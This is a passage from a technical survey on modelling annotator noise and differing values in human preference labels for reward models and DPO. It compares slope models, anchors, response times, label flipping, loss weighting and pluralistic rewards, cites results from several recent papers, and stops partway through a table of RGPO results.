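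The method estimates noise from the labels, but it is uncertain what its estimates on PRISM measure. PRISM has no overlap between annotators, so a group would appear more reliable if it asked questions with clearer answers or if its values were closer to the majority's. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat all the comparisons as independent even though they come from 1,500 people and many share the same scores. The study doesn't test whether the varying slope predicts held-out PRISM labels better than a single one.

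Liu and colleagues also used the learned reward for best-of-n selection, choosing the response with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimate. A separate reward model scored the lower-bound choice higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. In the simplest version, the gains were about 1% to 2%. This supports using confidence bounds, but both selection methods used the same reward model, so it doesn't show that the varying slope helped.

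### What response times add

Response times offer evidence from outside the labels. In the perceptual task, where the experimenters set the true gap, Xing measured how much a single choice and its response time revealed:

| Measurement | What it is informative about | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Label | which option is better | 0.33 bits |
| Label | size of the gap | 0.0001 bits |
| Response time | size of the gap | 0.035 bits |

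A single label gives almost no information about the size of the gap between two options, because the better option is equally likely to be on either side. Response times give some information, since the average fell from 2.2 seconds when the options were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. But one response time gives only 0.035 bits. If the seven gap levels were equally common, the uncertainty about the size of the gap would be 1.95 bits, so one response time would remove less than 2% of it.

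Xing argues that annotation projects can use response times to tell a near-tie from a large difference that annotators fail to see. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because differences of the same size were about equally visible throughout. A hidden error in a fluent answer might slow a careful reader as much as a near-tie does, while a hurried reader might miss the error and choose quickly.

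The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, makes the limitation precise. A person gathers evidence at an average rate v until it reaches a threshold b for one option. With one unit of noise per unit of time, the log odds of a correct choice and the mean decision time are

log odds = 2vb and time = (b/v)·tanh(vb)

A person with v = 0.5 and b = 1 and a person with v = 1 and b = 0.5 both have log odds of 1, but the first takes four times as long to respond on average. Response times can therefore separate the rate of evidence, v, from the amount of care, b. But v is itself the product of the size of the difference and how visible it is, so the original ambiguity remains unless visibility is the same across prompts.

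Response times are also harder to interpret for text, because people take longer to read long responses and sometimes leave their desks. *ResponseRank* uses response times as a proxy for preference strength but warns that these signals are often noisy and confounded. Comparing an annotator's times only across pairs of similar length would remove some of the confounding.

### Two anchors for each response

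Comparisons don't show how good a response is on an absolute scale. Ratings such as "acceptable" or "good" can, if the words mean the same thing on every prompt.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from a model in which the value an annotator sees in a response is normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

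Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The denominator plays the role of a noise temperature, though here it belongs to the responses and not to the annotator. Multiplying every r and s by the same positive number leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine them. Fang and colleagues prove this for one factor across the whole dataset. Since each comparison stays within one prompt, a flexible model could use a different factor for every prompt.

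Their remedy uses two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, with t₁ < t₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the value of a response exceeds each threshold, and let z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). Then r − t₁ = s·z₁ and r − t₂ = s·z₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1. If 97.7% of ratings put a response above acceptable and 50% put it above good, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so s = 0.5 and r = 1. If only 63% put another response above acceptable and 50% put it above good, then s = 3 and r is again 1. The consistently rated response would beat a response with a mean of 0 and the same spread 92% of the time, while the inconsistently rated one would win the equivalent comparison 59% of the time. The second gap would look much smaller from the comparisons alone, but the anchors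 show that both are 1.

A single threshold would give one equation for two unknowns. Two thresholds are enough, provided they stay fixed across prompts and the ratings and comparisons reflect the same underlying value with the same noise.

In the experiments, it is unclear whose noise the method estimates. Preference datasets rarely include the ratings the method needs, so Fang and colleagues created them with an external reward model or an AI judge. They converted each response's score into two yes-or-no labels, using cutoffs from the distribution of all scores. One score per response does not directly measure how much raters vary, so the model has to learn the spread from differences between similar responses. Part of that spread may reflect how hard the external scores are to predict rather than how much the human annotators disagree.

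When a three-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on MultiPref, its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, was 71.7% with Bradley-Terry and 73.2% with the normal model without anchors. Adding anchors raised accuracy to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on their source. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the version with anchors from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% for Bradley-Terry. After training on HelpSteer3, the anchored versions beat Bradley-Terry on both benchmarks. Some of the gain may come from the external scorer's information about which responses are good, which the other models did not have. Training with half of the anchor labels gave nearly the same RewardBench accuracy as training with all of them.

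### Noise levels from a language model

Other methods set the noise level of each comparison from outside information rather than from the labels. Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan's *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's label is expected to match their true preference. That expectation can come from signals such as time spent or from a language model's prediction of how hard the comparison is. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods. If the predicted reliability is wrong, the reward gaps will be wrong by the same factor, and the mistake can't be detected from the labels.

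He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, apply a similar idea to DPO. Three language models rate each pair from 0 to 1 on the size of the quality gap and on their confidence that the recorded preference is justified. Each model answers three versions of the question. The coefficient for the pair is then

β = 0.03 + 0.27 × gap rating × confidence

with a median over the versions and an average over the models. The result is fixed before training begins, so the method assumes the noise level.

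Making β depend on the size of the gap is hard to justify as a correction for noise. For a KL coefficient of λ, the correct DPO coefficient is γλ, which depends on the slope γ but not on the gap Δ. If the ratings were perfect, the gap rating would be proportional to Δ and the confidence to γ. Apart from the constant 0.03, β would then be proportional to γΔ, which is also the log odds of the labels. The optimal margin is the log odds divided by β, so it would be the same for every pair, regardless of the size of the gap. The practical effect may differ, because training rarely reaches this optimum and a larger β gives a pair larger updates early on.

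He and colleagues trained four models on 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

| Method | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random β for each pair | 6.0% | 39.4% | not reported | 32.0% |
| Best single β of three | 7.5% | 41.1% | 32.6% | 34.8% |
| Average over all three raters | 6.8% | 41.0% | not reported | 34.2% |
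| Best choice of raters and question | 7.6% | 42.2% | 31.2% | 34.2% |

The ratings contain useful information, since they did better than random coefficients wherever both were tested. But the average over all raters never beat a well-chosen single β. The best combination of raters and question beat it on two models, by 0.1 and 1.1 points, though that combination was selected on the same benchmark. The main practical benefit is that a developer may avoid tuning β for each model.

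Reliability can also vary because labels are more likely to be flipped on some comparisons than on others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues adapt DPO to this case. The same ambiguity applies here, since frequent flips can make a very large gap between two responses look like a small one.

### Slopes that depend on the chosen answer

Cognitive biases are a harder case because they can make most annotators choose the worse response, which a low slope can't explain. In a well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken former student activist, and most judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

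Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to score how likely it is that the chosen response reflects a bias. For a score of d, the slope is σ(k(d₀ − d)), where d₀ is a threshold and k determines how sharply the slope falls around it. They tune d₀ and k on validation questions with known answers. They object to slopes based only on the question, because a tricky question would then lose its correct labels along with the wrong ones.

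But a slope that depends on the label no longer describes a noisy annotator. Suppose the correct answer has a reward 2 higher than the biased one, and the slope is 1 for labels that choose the correct answer and 0.1 for labels that choose the biased one. The formula then gives the two possible labels probabilities of 88% and 45%, which add up to 133%. The method is really reweighting labels by how the language model rates them. If 75% of labels favor the biased answer, an ordinary fit puts that answer ahead by 1.1, while a fit with these slopes puts the correct one ahead by about 1.6. The method can therefore reverse the preference of a large majority, on the assumption that the language model is right about the bias.

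Horter and colleagues tested this on CogBias, a set of questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, using simulated labels in which the biased answer was preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on the labels and then a policy with GRPO. The policy gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time with the varying slope and 1.8% with a fixed slope of 1, compared with 42.4% for the language model before this training.

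The size of this improvement depended on the judge's accuracy. After calibration on 20 labeled examples of each bias, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the policy's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed slope. For the four types on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. The judge could be checked because these questions had correct answers. That check isn't available for questions of taste or politics, where a judge could mistake an unpopular opinion for a bias.

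## Telling a noisy annotator from one with different values

Every reliability score so far assumes that all annotators perceive the same ordering of responses, some more clearly than others. In Dawid-Skene the ordering is a hidden true label, and in the slope model it is a shared reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls the idea that one reward describes everyone the preference homogeneity assumption. When this assumption fails, an annotator with different values can get the same score as one who guesses.

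### How a consistent annotator gets a slope of zero

Suppose Nadia always chooses the shorter answer, and the reward learned from the rest of the pool is unrelated to length. She then picks the answer with the higher reward in half of her comparisons. Because her labels are unrelated to the reward gap, her estimated slope is near zero, the same as for Omar, who flips a coin. Both annotators' labels therefore have almost no influence on the fit, even though answer length predicts every one of Nadia's.

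If Nadia prefers short answers and the rest of the pool prefers long ones, she looks like an adversarial annotator. A fit that allows negative slopes then counts each of her votes for a short answer as a vote for the long one.

Models with a hidden true label have the same problem. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority with its own correct answers on some items. As the share of such items grew, majority voting, Dawid-Skene and three related methods became less accurate about the minority's answers. Their own model has a separate true label for each group and a rate of random answering for each annotator. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the truth at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a similar model with a single true label. But the developer has to know which group each annotator belongs to.

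### Lukewarm coffee

Dropping the reliability scores and pooling everyone equally causes a different problem. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulates two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. For each comparison, the simulation picks one of them at random, offers two coffees at random temperatures, and records the choice but not who made it. A model trained on these labels serves lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

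The two annotators' preferences between iced and hot coffee cancel out, so the fitted gap between those options is small. One annotator prefers lukewarm coffee to iced, the other prefers it to hot, and both prefer it to the extremes of the scale.

Those shared dislikes also make opposed tastes hard to recognize. If each annotator always chose the coffee closer to their favorite, the two would still agree on 56% of random pairs in this setup. If we scored the iced-coffee drinker against the hot-coffee drinker's preferences, the iced-coffee drinker would seem to be almost guessing.

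Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two language models as annotators, one trained on short sentences and the other on long ones. The model trained on their mixed preferences produced medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. When a single simulated annotator favored both short and long sentences, training preserved both lengths.

A compromise is not always bad, since two people may both be fairly happy with it. Pooled labels can't show whether they are. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common groups judge summaries:

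| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so a pooled fit ranks it first by about 0.01. Pooling shrinks the large reward gaps behind the strong preferences, as it does when slopes are unequal.

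### Tests that separate noise from values

Three measurements can distinguish Nadia from Omar. The table shows the average result of each. These averages are for annotators who choose the response favored by their own reward at a fixed rate, which is 90% if they are careful, 60% if they are careless and 50% if they guess.

| Annotator | Agrees with the pool's reward | Repeats own label | Own reward predicts a new label |
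|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the pool's values | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Careless, shares the pool's values | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Careful, cares only about length | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| Careful, opposed to the pool | 10% | 82% | 90% |

About 20 repeated comparisons are enough to tell an annotator who gives the same answer 82% of the time from one who does so 50% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

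Annotators can disagree with one another and still be consistent in their own ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were. They agreed only weakly about similarity in meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33. But when they saw a pair again after a delay, in reversed order, no rating changed by more than one point. However, one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale, and the annotators were rating similarity rather than stating preferences.

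Preferences seem less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people changed 10% to 18% of their answers to controversial moral scenarios, and did so more often when the decision was slow or difficult.

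The repeat rate also limits how well any model can predict a person. If someone gives the same label twice with probability q, and the two answers are independent, even a perfect model of that person predicts at most this share of their labels:

½ · ( 1 + √(2q − 1) )

A repeat rate of 68% gives a ceiling of 80%. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) similarly describes the room for personalization as bounded by the accuracy of a shared reward model and the consistency of each user.

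**Patterns in the residuals.** An annotator's residual on a comparison is the label minus the probability that the fitted model gave it. Omar's residuals are unrelated to anything about the responses, while Nadia's follow length exactly. The simplest test adds a term to the slope model:

log odds = γₖΔ + wₖℓ

Here ℓ is the difference in length and wₖ is annotator k's personal weight on it. Format, tone or refusals can replace length. With many annotators and many features, some weights will look large by chance. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), a study of written explanations, accounts for this by shuffling annotators' identities among the responses to each item 5,000 times. The shuffle keeps the content of every item and removes only the habits that follow a person from one item to the next. It also works for preference labels if several people label each comparison.

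Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated how much weight 1,396 PRISM participants gave to response length. The average weight was 0.23 on a standardized scale, and the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses, other things being equal.

A residual pattern of choosing short answers doesn't prove that an annotator values brevity, because someone who wants to finish early would also choose them. What annotators write can help distinguish these explanations. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. Participants' relative priorities among general qualities, such as factuality or creativity, did not predict that weight.

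The most direct test is to fit a reward to one annotator's labels and see whether it predicts that annotator's held-out labels better than the pooled reward does. A few dozen labels would be enough for a rule as strong as Nadia's, but most real differences are weaker and need more. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations each. A simple pooled model ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. No kind of personal information that Chen and colleagues tried raised this by more than 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a better pooled model raised it by 1.11 points.

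The participants may still have differed from one another. The weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02, but the correlation was also below 0.05 in simulations with differences between people as large as those estimated for the whole group. With so few labels, a failed prediction isn't enough to distinguish a noisy annotator from one whose reward is too uncertain to use.

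### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* suggests that differences in taste are common. Excluding slight preferences, annotators favored opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned causes to the disagreements, often several per pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
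| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers attribute over 75% of the disagreements at least partly to ambiguous prompts or to individual preferences about matters such as length or complexity. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes. They also inferred the causes from the responses, without asking annotators the same questions again. A difference in length gives annotators a reason to disagree, but one of them may still have been careless.

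Reward models barely distinguished these disputed pairs from pairs on which annotators agree. A useful model would give the disputed pairs smaller reward gaps. When one pair of each type was drawn at random, the study's own Bradley-Terry models gave the disputed pair the smaller gap only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Two large published reward models did so 40% and 49% of the time. Training on every label instead of the majority label didn't help. One likely reason is that the responses in a disputed pair often differ in conspicuous features, such as length, that the models have learned to reward on average.

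AI judges picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and in 73% of those with strong agreement.

The study's own reward model predicts a mean and a spread for each response. It identified disputed pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and was as accurate as Bradley-Terry at predicting preferences. But both careless annotators and annotators with opposed values can produce a wide spread, so the method can detect disagreement but can't determine its cause.

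### Labels without a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer a question without having any preference, or construct one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Labels produced this way may be neither errors about a shared reward nor evidence of a personal one. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, an annotator gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two equivalent requests for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

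Researchers examined 44 cases in which PRISM participants had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% as having no underlying preference and 32% as preferences constructed during the task. Most of the rest looked like misunderstandings of the task. These percentages apply only to cases chosen for their inconsistency, and the researchers assigned the categories by judgment.

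They argue that these cases need different remedies, so simply adding more noise parameters isn't enough. A developer should drop or down-weight a label with no preference behind it, but should write better questions if a preference changes with the wording. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, the developer should fix the instructions. Repeating questions can't reveal this difference in interpretation, because each person may apply their own meaning consistently.

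Under this argument, some inconsistent labels may still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, which a Bradley-Terry model can represent. They leave open whether filtering by consistency improves the trained reward model.

### Correcting outliers or keeping their views

One approach treats outliers' labels as corrupted evidence about a shared reward. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* fits a slope between −1 and 1 for each annotator, so that training can use, ignore or reverse their labels. Flipping the signs of the reward and every slope would fit the labels equally well, so the reward starts at zero to let the majority determine its direction. In simulations with ten annotators, each reliable, random or reversed, the method found the right ordering about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered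 reversed ones. When three out of four annotators were reversed, it learned the opposite of the true reward every time.

The gains carried over to simulated robots. When one of four annotators gave reversed labels, a robot arm learned to sweep an object into a hole about 85% of the time, compared with nearly 0% when all annotators were weighted equally. Reversed labels could be more useful than random ones. When labels were scarce, replacing a random annotator with a reversed one improved the result in three of four matched comparisons on a walking task.

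All of these annotators were simulated from one true reward, so a reversed label was an error by construction. The same correction does harm when people really want opposite things. Suppose 70 annotators prefer long answers and 30 prefer short ones, each with a reward gap of 1 and a slope of 1.

| Method | Gap in favor of the long answer |
|---|---|
| Average of the annotators' own rewards | 0.40 |
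| Pooling | 0.37 |
| Ignoring the 30 | 1.00 |
| Negative slope for the 30 | 1.00 |

Pooling gives a reward close to the average, while both corrections give the reward that would result if everyone preferred long answers. When the slope is negative, the minority's own labels are counted as evidence against what the minority prefers.

If the 30 had instead misread the scale and reported the opposite of what they meant, the right answer would be 1.00. Their labels, repeat rates, residuals and separate rewards would look the same in both cases. Gold questions on matters of fact can help distinguish the two, because someone who reads the scale backward will get those wrong too, while someone who likes short answers will not.

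Removing outliers can discard honest annotators along with spammers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) compared common methods for filtering out spammers and found that many detected them about equally accurately, but some removed far more honest annotators who disagreed with the rest. Most spammers were statistically similar to good annotators, so removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers more accurately.

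The other approach keeps the disagreement by learning several rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give reward function rⱼ a weight αⱼ and require, for every pair of responses, that

Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[ rⱼ(x, A) > rⱼ(x, B) ] = share of annotators who prefer A

A developer then trains a separate policy on each reward, and can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or draw a policy at random according to the weights. The method works without annotator identities, and a small set of rewards can match the shares closely. It does not recover the actual groups of annotators, because infinitely many mixtures produce the same shares.

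This approach can make the opposite mistake of representing errors as opinions. In the example with 70 and 30 annotators, 41% of the labels favor the short answer because of noise, although only 30% of the annotators prefer it. Rewards fitted to those labels would give short answers a weight of 41%. If 10% of the labels on a factual question are slips, 10% of the weight goes to rewards that favor the wrong answer.

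A model can include both differences in values and noise, as Ivey and colleagues' does for categories. For comparisons, it would give each group g its own reward and each annotator k in that group a slope:

P(k prefers A) = σ( γₖ · Δ_g )

Fitting a separate reward function to each group of annotators requires knowing who gave each label, and either knowing the groups already or having enough labels to infer them. It also leaves each group's unit of reward undetermined, so the labels can't show whether one group cares more than another. Anyone who averages the groups' rewards therefore has to decide how to compare them.

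### Which tasks favor each approach

Correcting outlying labels makes most sense where an answer can be checked. An annotator who prefers a program that crashes or an answer that gives the wrong dose has usually made a mistake, so a rare dissenting label is little evidence of different values. Learning several rewards makes more sense for creative writing, personal advice and style, where annotators who disagree can both be right about what they want, though a single reward is enough where people agree.

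Agreement between experts roughly follows this division. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The experts were far from unanimous even in law, so the subject alone isn't enough to tell whether a particular disagreement is an error.

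It is harder to tell whether disagreement about safety reflects noise or different values. Halpern and colleagues suggest that people may share a standard for safety, and Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. But annotators do disagree about safety. *Diverging Preferences* reports that in a fifth of the disputed MultiPref pairs, both responses were refusals but turned the user down in different ways. A developer may still want one rule for everyone, but should choose it openly rather than impose it through a reliability score that discounts whoever disagrees.

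Many comparisons mix fact and taste, such as when a long answer contains an error and a short one is correct but curt. Projects can separate the two by asking about accuracy and overall preference in different questions, much as MultiPref does. The accuracy labels can then show who makes mistakes, and differences in overall preference among accurate annotators are more likely to reflect their values.

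## Training on reliability estimates

A project that has estimated each annotator's reliability can use the estimates to choose which labels to train on, change the labels, weight them, or change the formula that links labels to rewards. These choices affect the reward scale very differently.

### Five ways to use an estimate

| Use | What it changes | Effect on the fitted reward gaps |
|---|---|---|
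| Drop unreliable annotators | Which labels remain | Gaps follow the slopes of the remaining annotators |
| Replace votes with an inferred label | Each comparison gets one definite label | Gap sizes depend on when training stops |
| Train on a label probability | The target is a probability | The gap equals the log odds of that probability |
| Weight the loss | How much each comparison counts | None on a pair whose labels all have the same weight |
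| Put the slope inside the logistic function | How a gap translates into a label | The gap equals the log odds divided by the slope |

Dropping annotators who are close to guessing loses little information. For small gaps, the information in a label is proportional to the square of the annotator's slope. If the careful annotator (slope 2) and the careless one (slope 0.2) label equally often, dropping the careless one loses 1% of the information. Dropping someone with a slope of 1 would lose 20%. Any differences among the remaining annotators would still distort the scale.

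A project can also act on individual comparisons, by removing those with suspect labels or reversing their labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods for cleaning preference data on four datasets. In one method, a label is suspect if more than half of six public reward models disagree with it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, a Llama 3 model trained with DPO on the original data scored an average of 6.32 under a separate reward model. Removing the suspect comparisons raised the score to 8.48, while reversing their labels lowered it to 3.18. Removal beat reversal on the other three datasets too. In a sample from HelpSteer2 that Yeh and Li read, many of the suspect comparisons had vague prompts, which reversing the label doesn't fix.

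Reversing labels is also risky because a single label is weak evidence of whether it was flipped. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) consider guessing whether one label was flipped when the true reward gap Δ is known and flipped and unflipped labels are equally common. The best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), which is 27% at a gap of 1, 10% at 2.2 and 1.2% at 4.4.

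### Training on label probabilities

To preserve the reward scale, the training target should be the share of annotators who prefer A, because Dawid-Skene's probability that A is better doesn't reflect the size of the quality gap between A and B.

Fang and colleagues compute vote shares by counting a tie as half a vote for each response, so two votes for A, one for B and one tie give A 62.5%. The raw share is too extreme when there are few votes, so *VPO* (2024) uses a Bayesian estimate that takes the number of votes into account. With a uniform prior, for example, a 3–0 vote gives 80% and a 30–0 vote gives 97%.

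Conservative DPO trains on a probability p by applying the DPO loss to the label with weight p and to its reverse with weight 1 − p. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) points out that the updates stop when the model's predicted probability equals p. It proposes instead multiplying the margin inside the logistic function by 2p − 1, which nearly removes the updates from pairs with p near 1/2. Although this factor scales the margin as a slope would, it depends on how close the vote was and not on who voted, so it doesn't correct for differences in annotator reliability.

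Smoothing labels that are already noisy makes the compression worse. Suppose reliable annotators would prefer A 90% of the time, a gap of 2.2, but everyone has a flip rate of 10%. The observed rate is 82%, so an ordinary fit gives a gap of 1.5. Smoothing every label by 10% lowers the target to 76% and the gap to 1.1. Luo and colleagues describe another method, rDPO, as an unbiased correction for a known flip rate. In this example it would restore the gap of 2.2.

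Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the flip rates while training the policy. Each annotator k has a reliability ηₖ, as in Crowd-BT, and the DPO margin takes the place of the reward gap. If the current policy gives a label probability p, the probability that the label is correct is

c = pηₖ / [ pηₖ + (1 − p)(1 − ηₖ) ]

Training weights the label by c and its reverse by 1 − c, and moves ηₖ toward the annotator's average c. For an annotator with η = 0.9, c is 0.90 when the policy assigns the label a probability p of 50%, and 0.32 when p is 5%. This corrects the reward scale if the errors are flips, but not if they come from unequal slopes.

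On MultiPref, where the method used a separate reliability for each annotator, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B. But the gains were similar, at 3.3 and 7.0 points, on UltraFeedback-based data without annotator identities, where Cao and colleagues used a single reliability for all labels. Much of the benefit may therefore come from doubting individual labels rather than telling annotators apart. The 7.0-point gain came from the settings with the highest length-adjusted win rate, and other settings gave gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points.

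### A loss weight is not a slope

Many methods multiply the loss on each label by a reliability score. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, suggest basing this score on how consistently an annotator answers repeated, reworded and reordered questions.

Let P be the share of labels that favor A, and let d be the fitted reward gap. With a loss weight w, the expected loss on the pair is

w · [ − P log σ(d) − (1 − P) log σ(−d) ]

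Its derivative with respect to d is −w[ P − σ(d) ]. This is zero when σ(d) = P, so

d = ln[ P/(1 − P) ]

The weight has dropped out. With a slope γ inside the logistic function, the derivative is instead −γ[ P − σ(γd) ], which is zero when

d = (1/γ) · ln[ P/(1 − P) ]

Suppose the careful annotator labels a coding pair and the careless one labels a medical pair, both with a true gap of 1. The log odds are 2 and 0.2, and the fitted gaps are the same, whatever the loss weights. If the function includes the slopes, both fitted gaps are 1. Only the slope corrects the reward scale. A loss weight changes how much a comparison counts in training, so a weight of 2 has the same effect as including the comparison twice. This matters when the reward model can't fit every pair.

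When annotators with different weights label the same pair, the weights change the mixture of labels and so can change the fitted gap. If the two annotators share every pair and the careful one's labels count ten times as much, a true gap of 1 gives a fitted gap of 1.74, and a true gap of 4 gives 3.53. The ratio of the fitted gaps is about 2, compared with 1.8 without weights and a true ratio of 4, so even a tenfold weight leaves most of the compression.

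The one exception is weighting labels by which response they favor. If labels for A have weight w_A and labels for B have weight w_B, the fitted gap shifts by ln(w_A/w_B). In the flip-rate example, counting each label for the better response about twice as much would restore the gap of 2.2. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that with ideal weights of this kind, DPO on noisy labels reaches the same optimum as DPO on clean labels. But the right ratio depends on the true preference, so the method has to estimate it from the model's own rewards during training.

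A slope helps only if it varies with the errors. In the cognitive bias experiments, Horter and colleagues also tried fixed slopes of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and a random slope for each question. The policy was correct only about 2% of the time in each case, as it was with the fixed slope of 1. A common slope only rescales the reward, and a random one is unrelated to which labels are wrong.

### When the model memorizes its labels

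The derivation assumes that each pair, or a group of similar pairs, has enough labels to give a preference rate strictly between 0% and 100%. Most comparisons have one label, and a large network can fit them all. The loss then has no minimum at finite scores, because widening the score gap in favor of the chosen response always lowers it.

Loss weights lose most of their effect when the model can separate the training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced deep networks early in training, but that this influence faded once the networks could separate the training data. For linear models, *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) explains that weights don't affect the final solution on data the model can separate, but do affect it on the rest. *Understand the Effect of Importance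 Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that the effect also faded on separable synthetic data.

Slopes have a more serious problem. Suppose, as in Kruzhilov's stopping rule, that training on a label effectively ends when the derivative of its loss falls below 0.01. The table shows the gap a single label then produces.

| Value | Used as a loss weight | Used as a slope |
|---|---|---|
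| 2 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 14.7 |

The first update is the same size under both methods, so they look alike early in training. Later, the careless annotator's single label produces by far the largest reward gap, because a low slope makes the label probable only if the gap is very large. The slope corrects the scale only while the reward model averages over many labels through shared features. Developers who use slopes should therefore stop training when the loss on held-out comparisons stops improving.

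### RGPO's results

RGPO, which Huang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces votes with inferred labels, removes comparisons and weights the loss. It first infers a label for each comparison with Dawid-Skene and discards the ties. For each remaining comparison, it adds up the reliability scores of the annotators who voted for each response, ignoring tie votes. If P is A's share of that total and H(P) is its entropy in bits, the consistency is s = 1 − H(P), and the loss weight is

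½ · [ 1 + tanh(s/c) ]

Here c is a scaling coefficient with a default of 1. Consistency ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, so the weight ranges only from 0.50 to 0.88. For four equally reliable annotators, a 4–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–1 vote gets 0.59.

The weight can also contradict the inferred label. When Priya (90% accurate) voted for A and Sam and Tom (60% each) voted for B, Dawid-Skene gave A an 80% chance of being better. With those accuracies as reliability scores, A's share is 43%, so RGPO would train on A with a weight of 0.51, almost the minimum.

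Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using the helpfulness labels from MultiPref and from 11,824 HelpSteer2 comparisons. They used LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters. The baselines were DPO and two variants, SimPO, which has no reference model, and IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. Each baseline counted all annotators' votes equally and dropped ties. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, without and with RGPO.

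| Data and method | Llama: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
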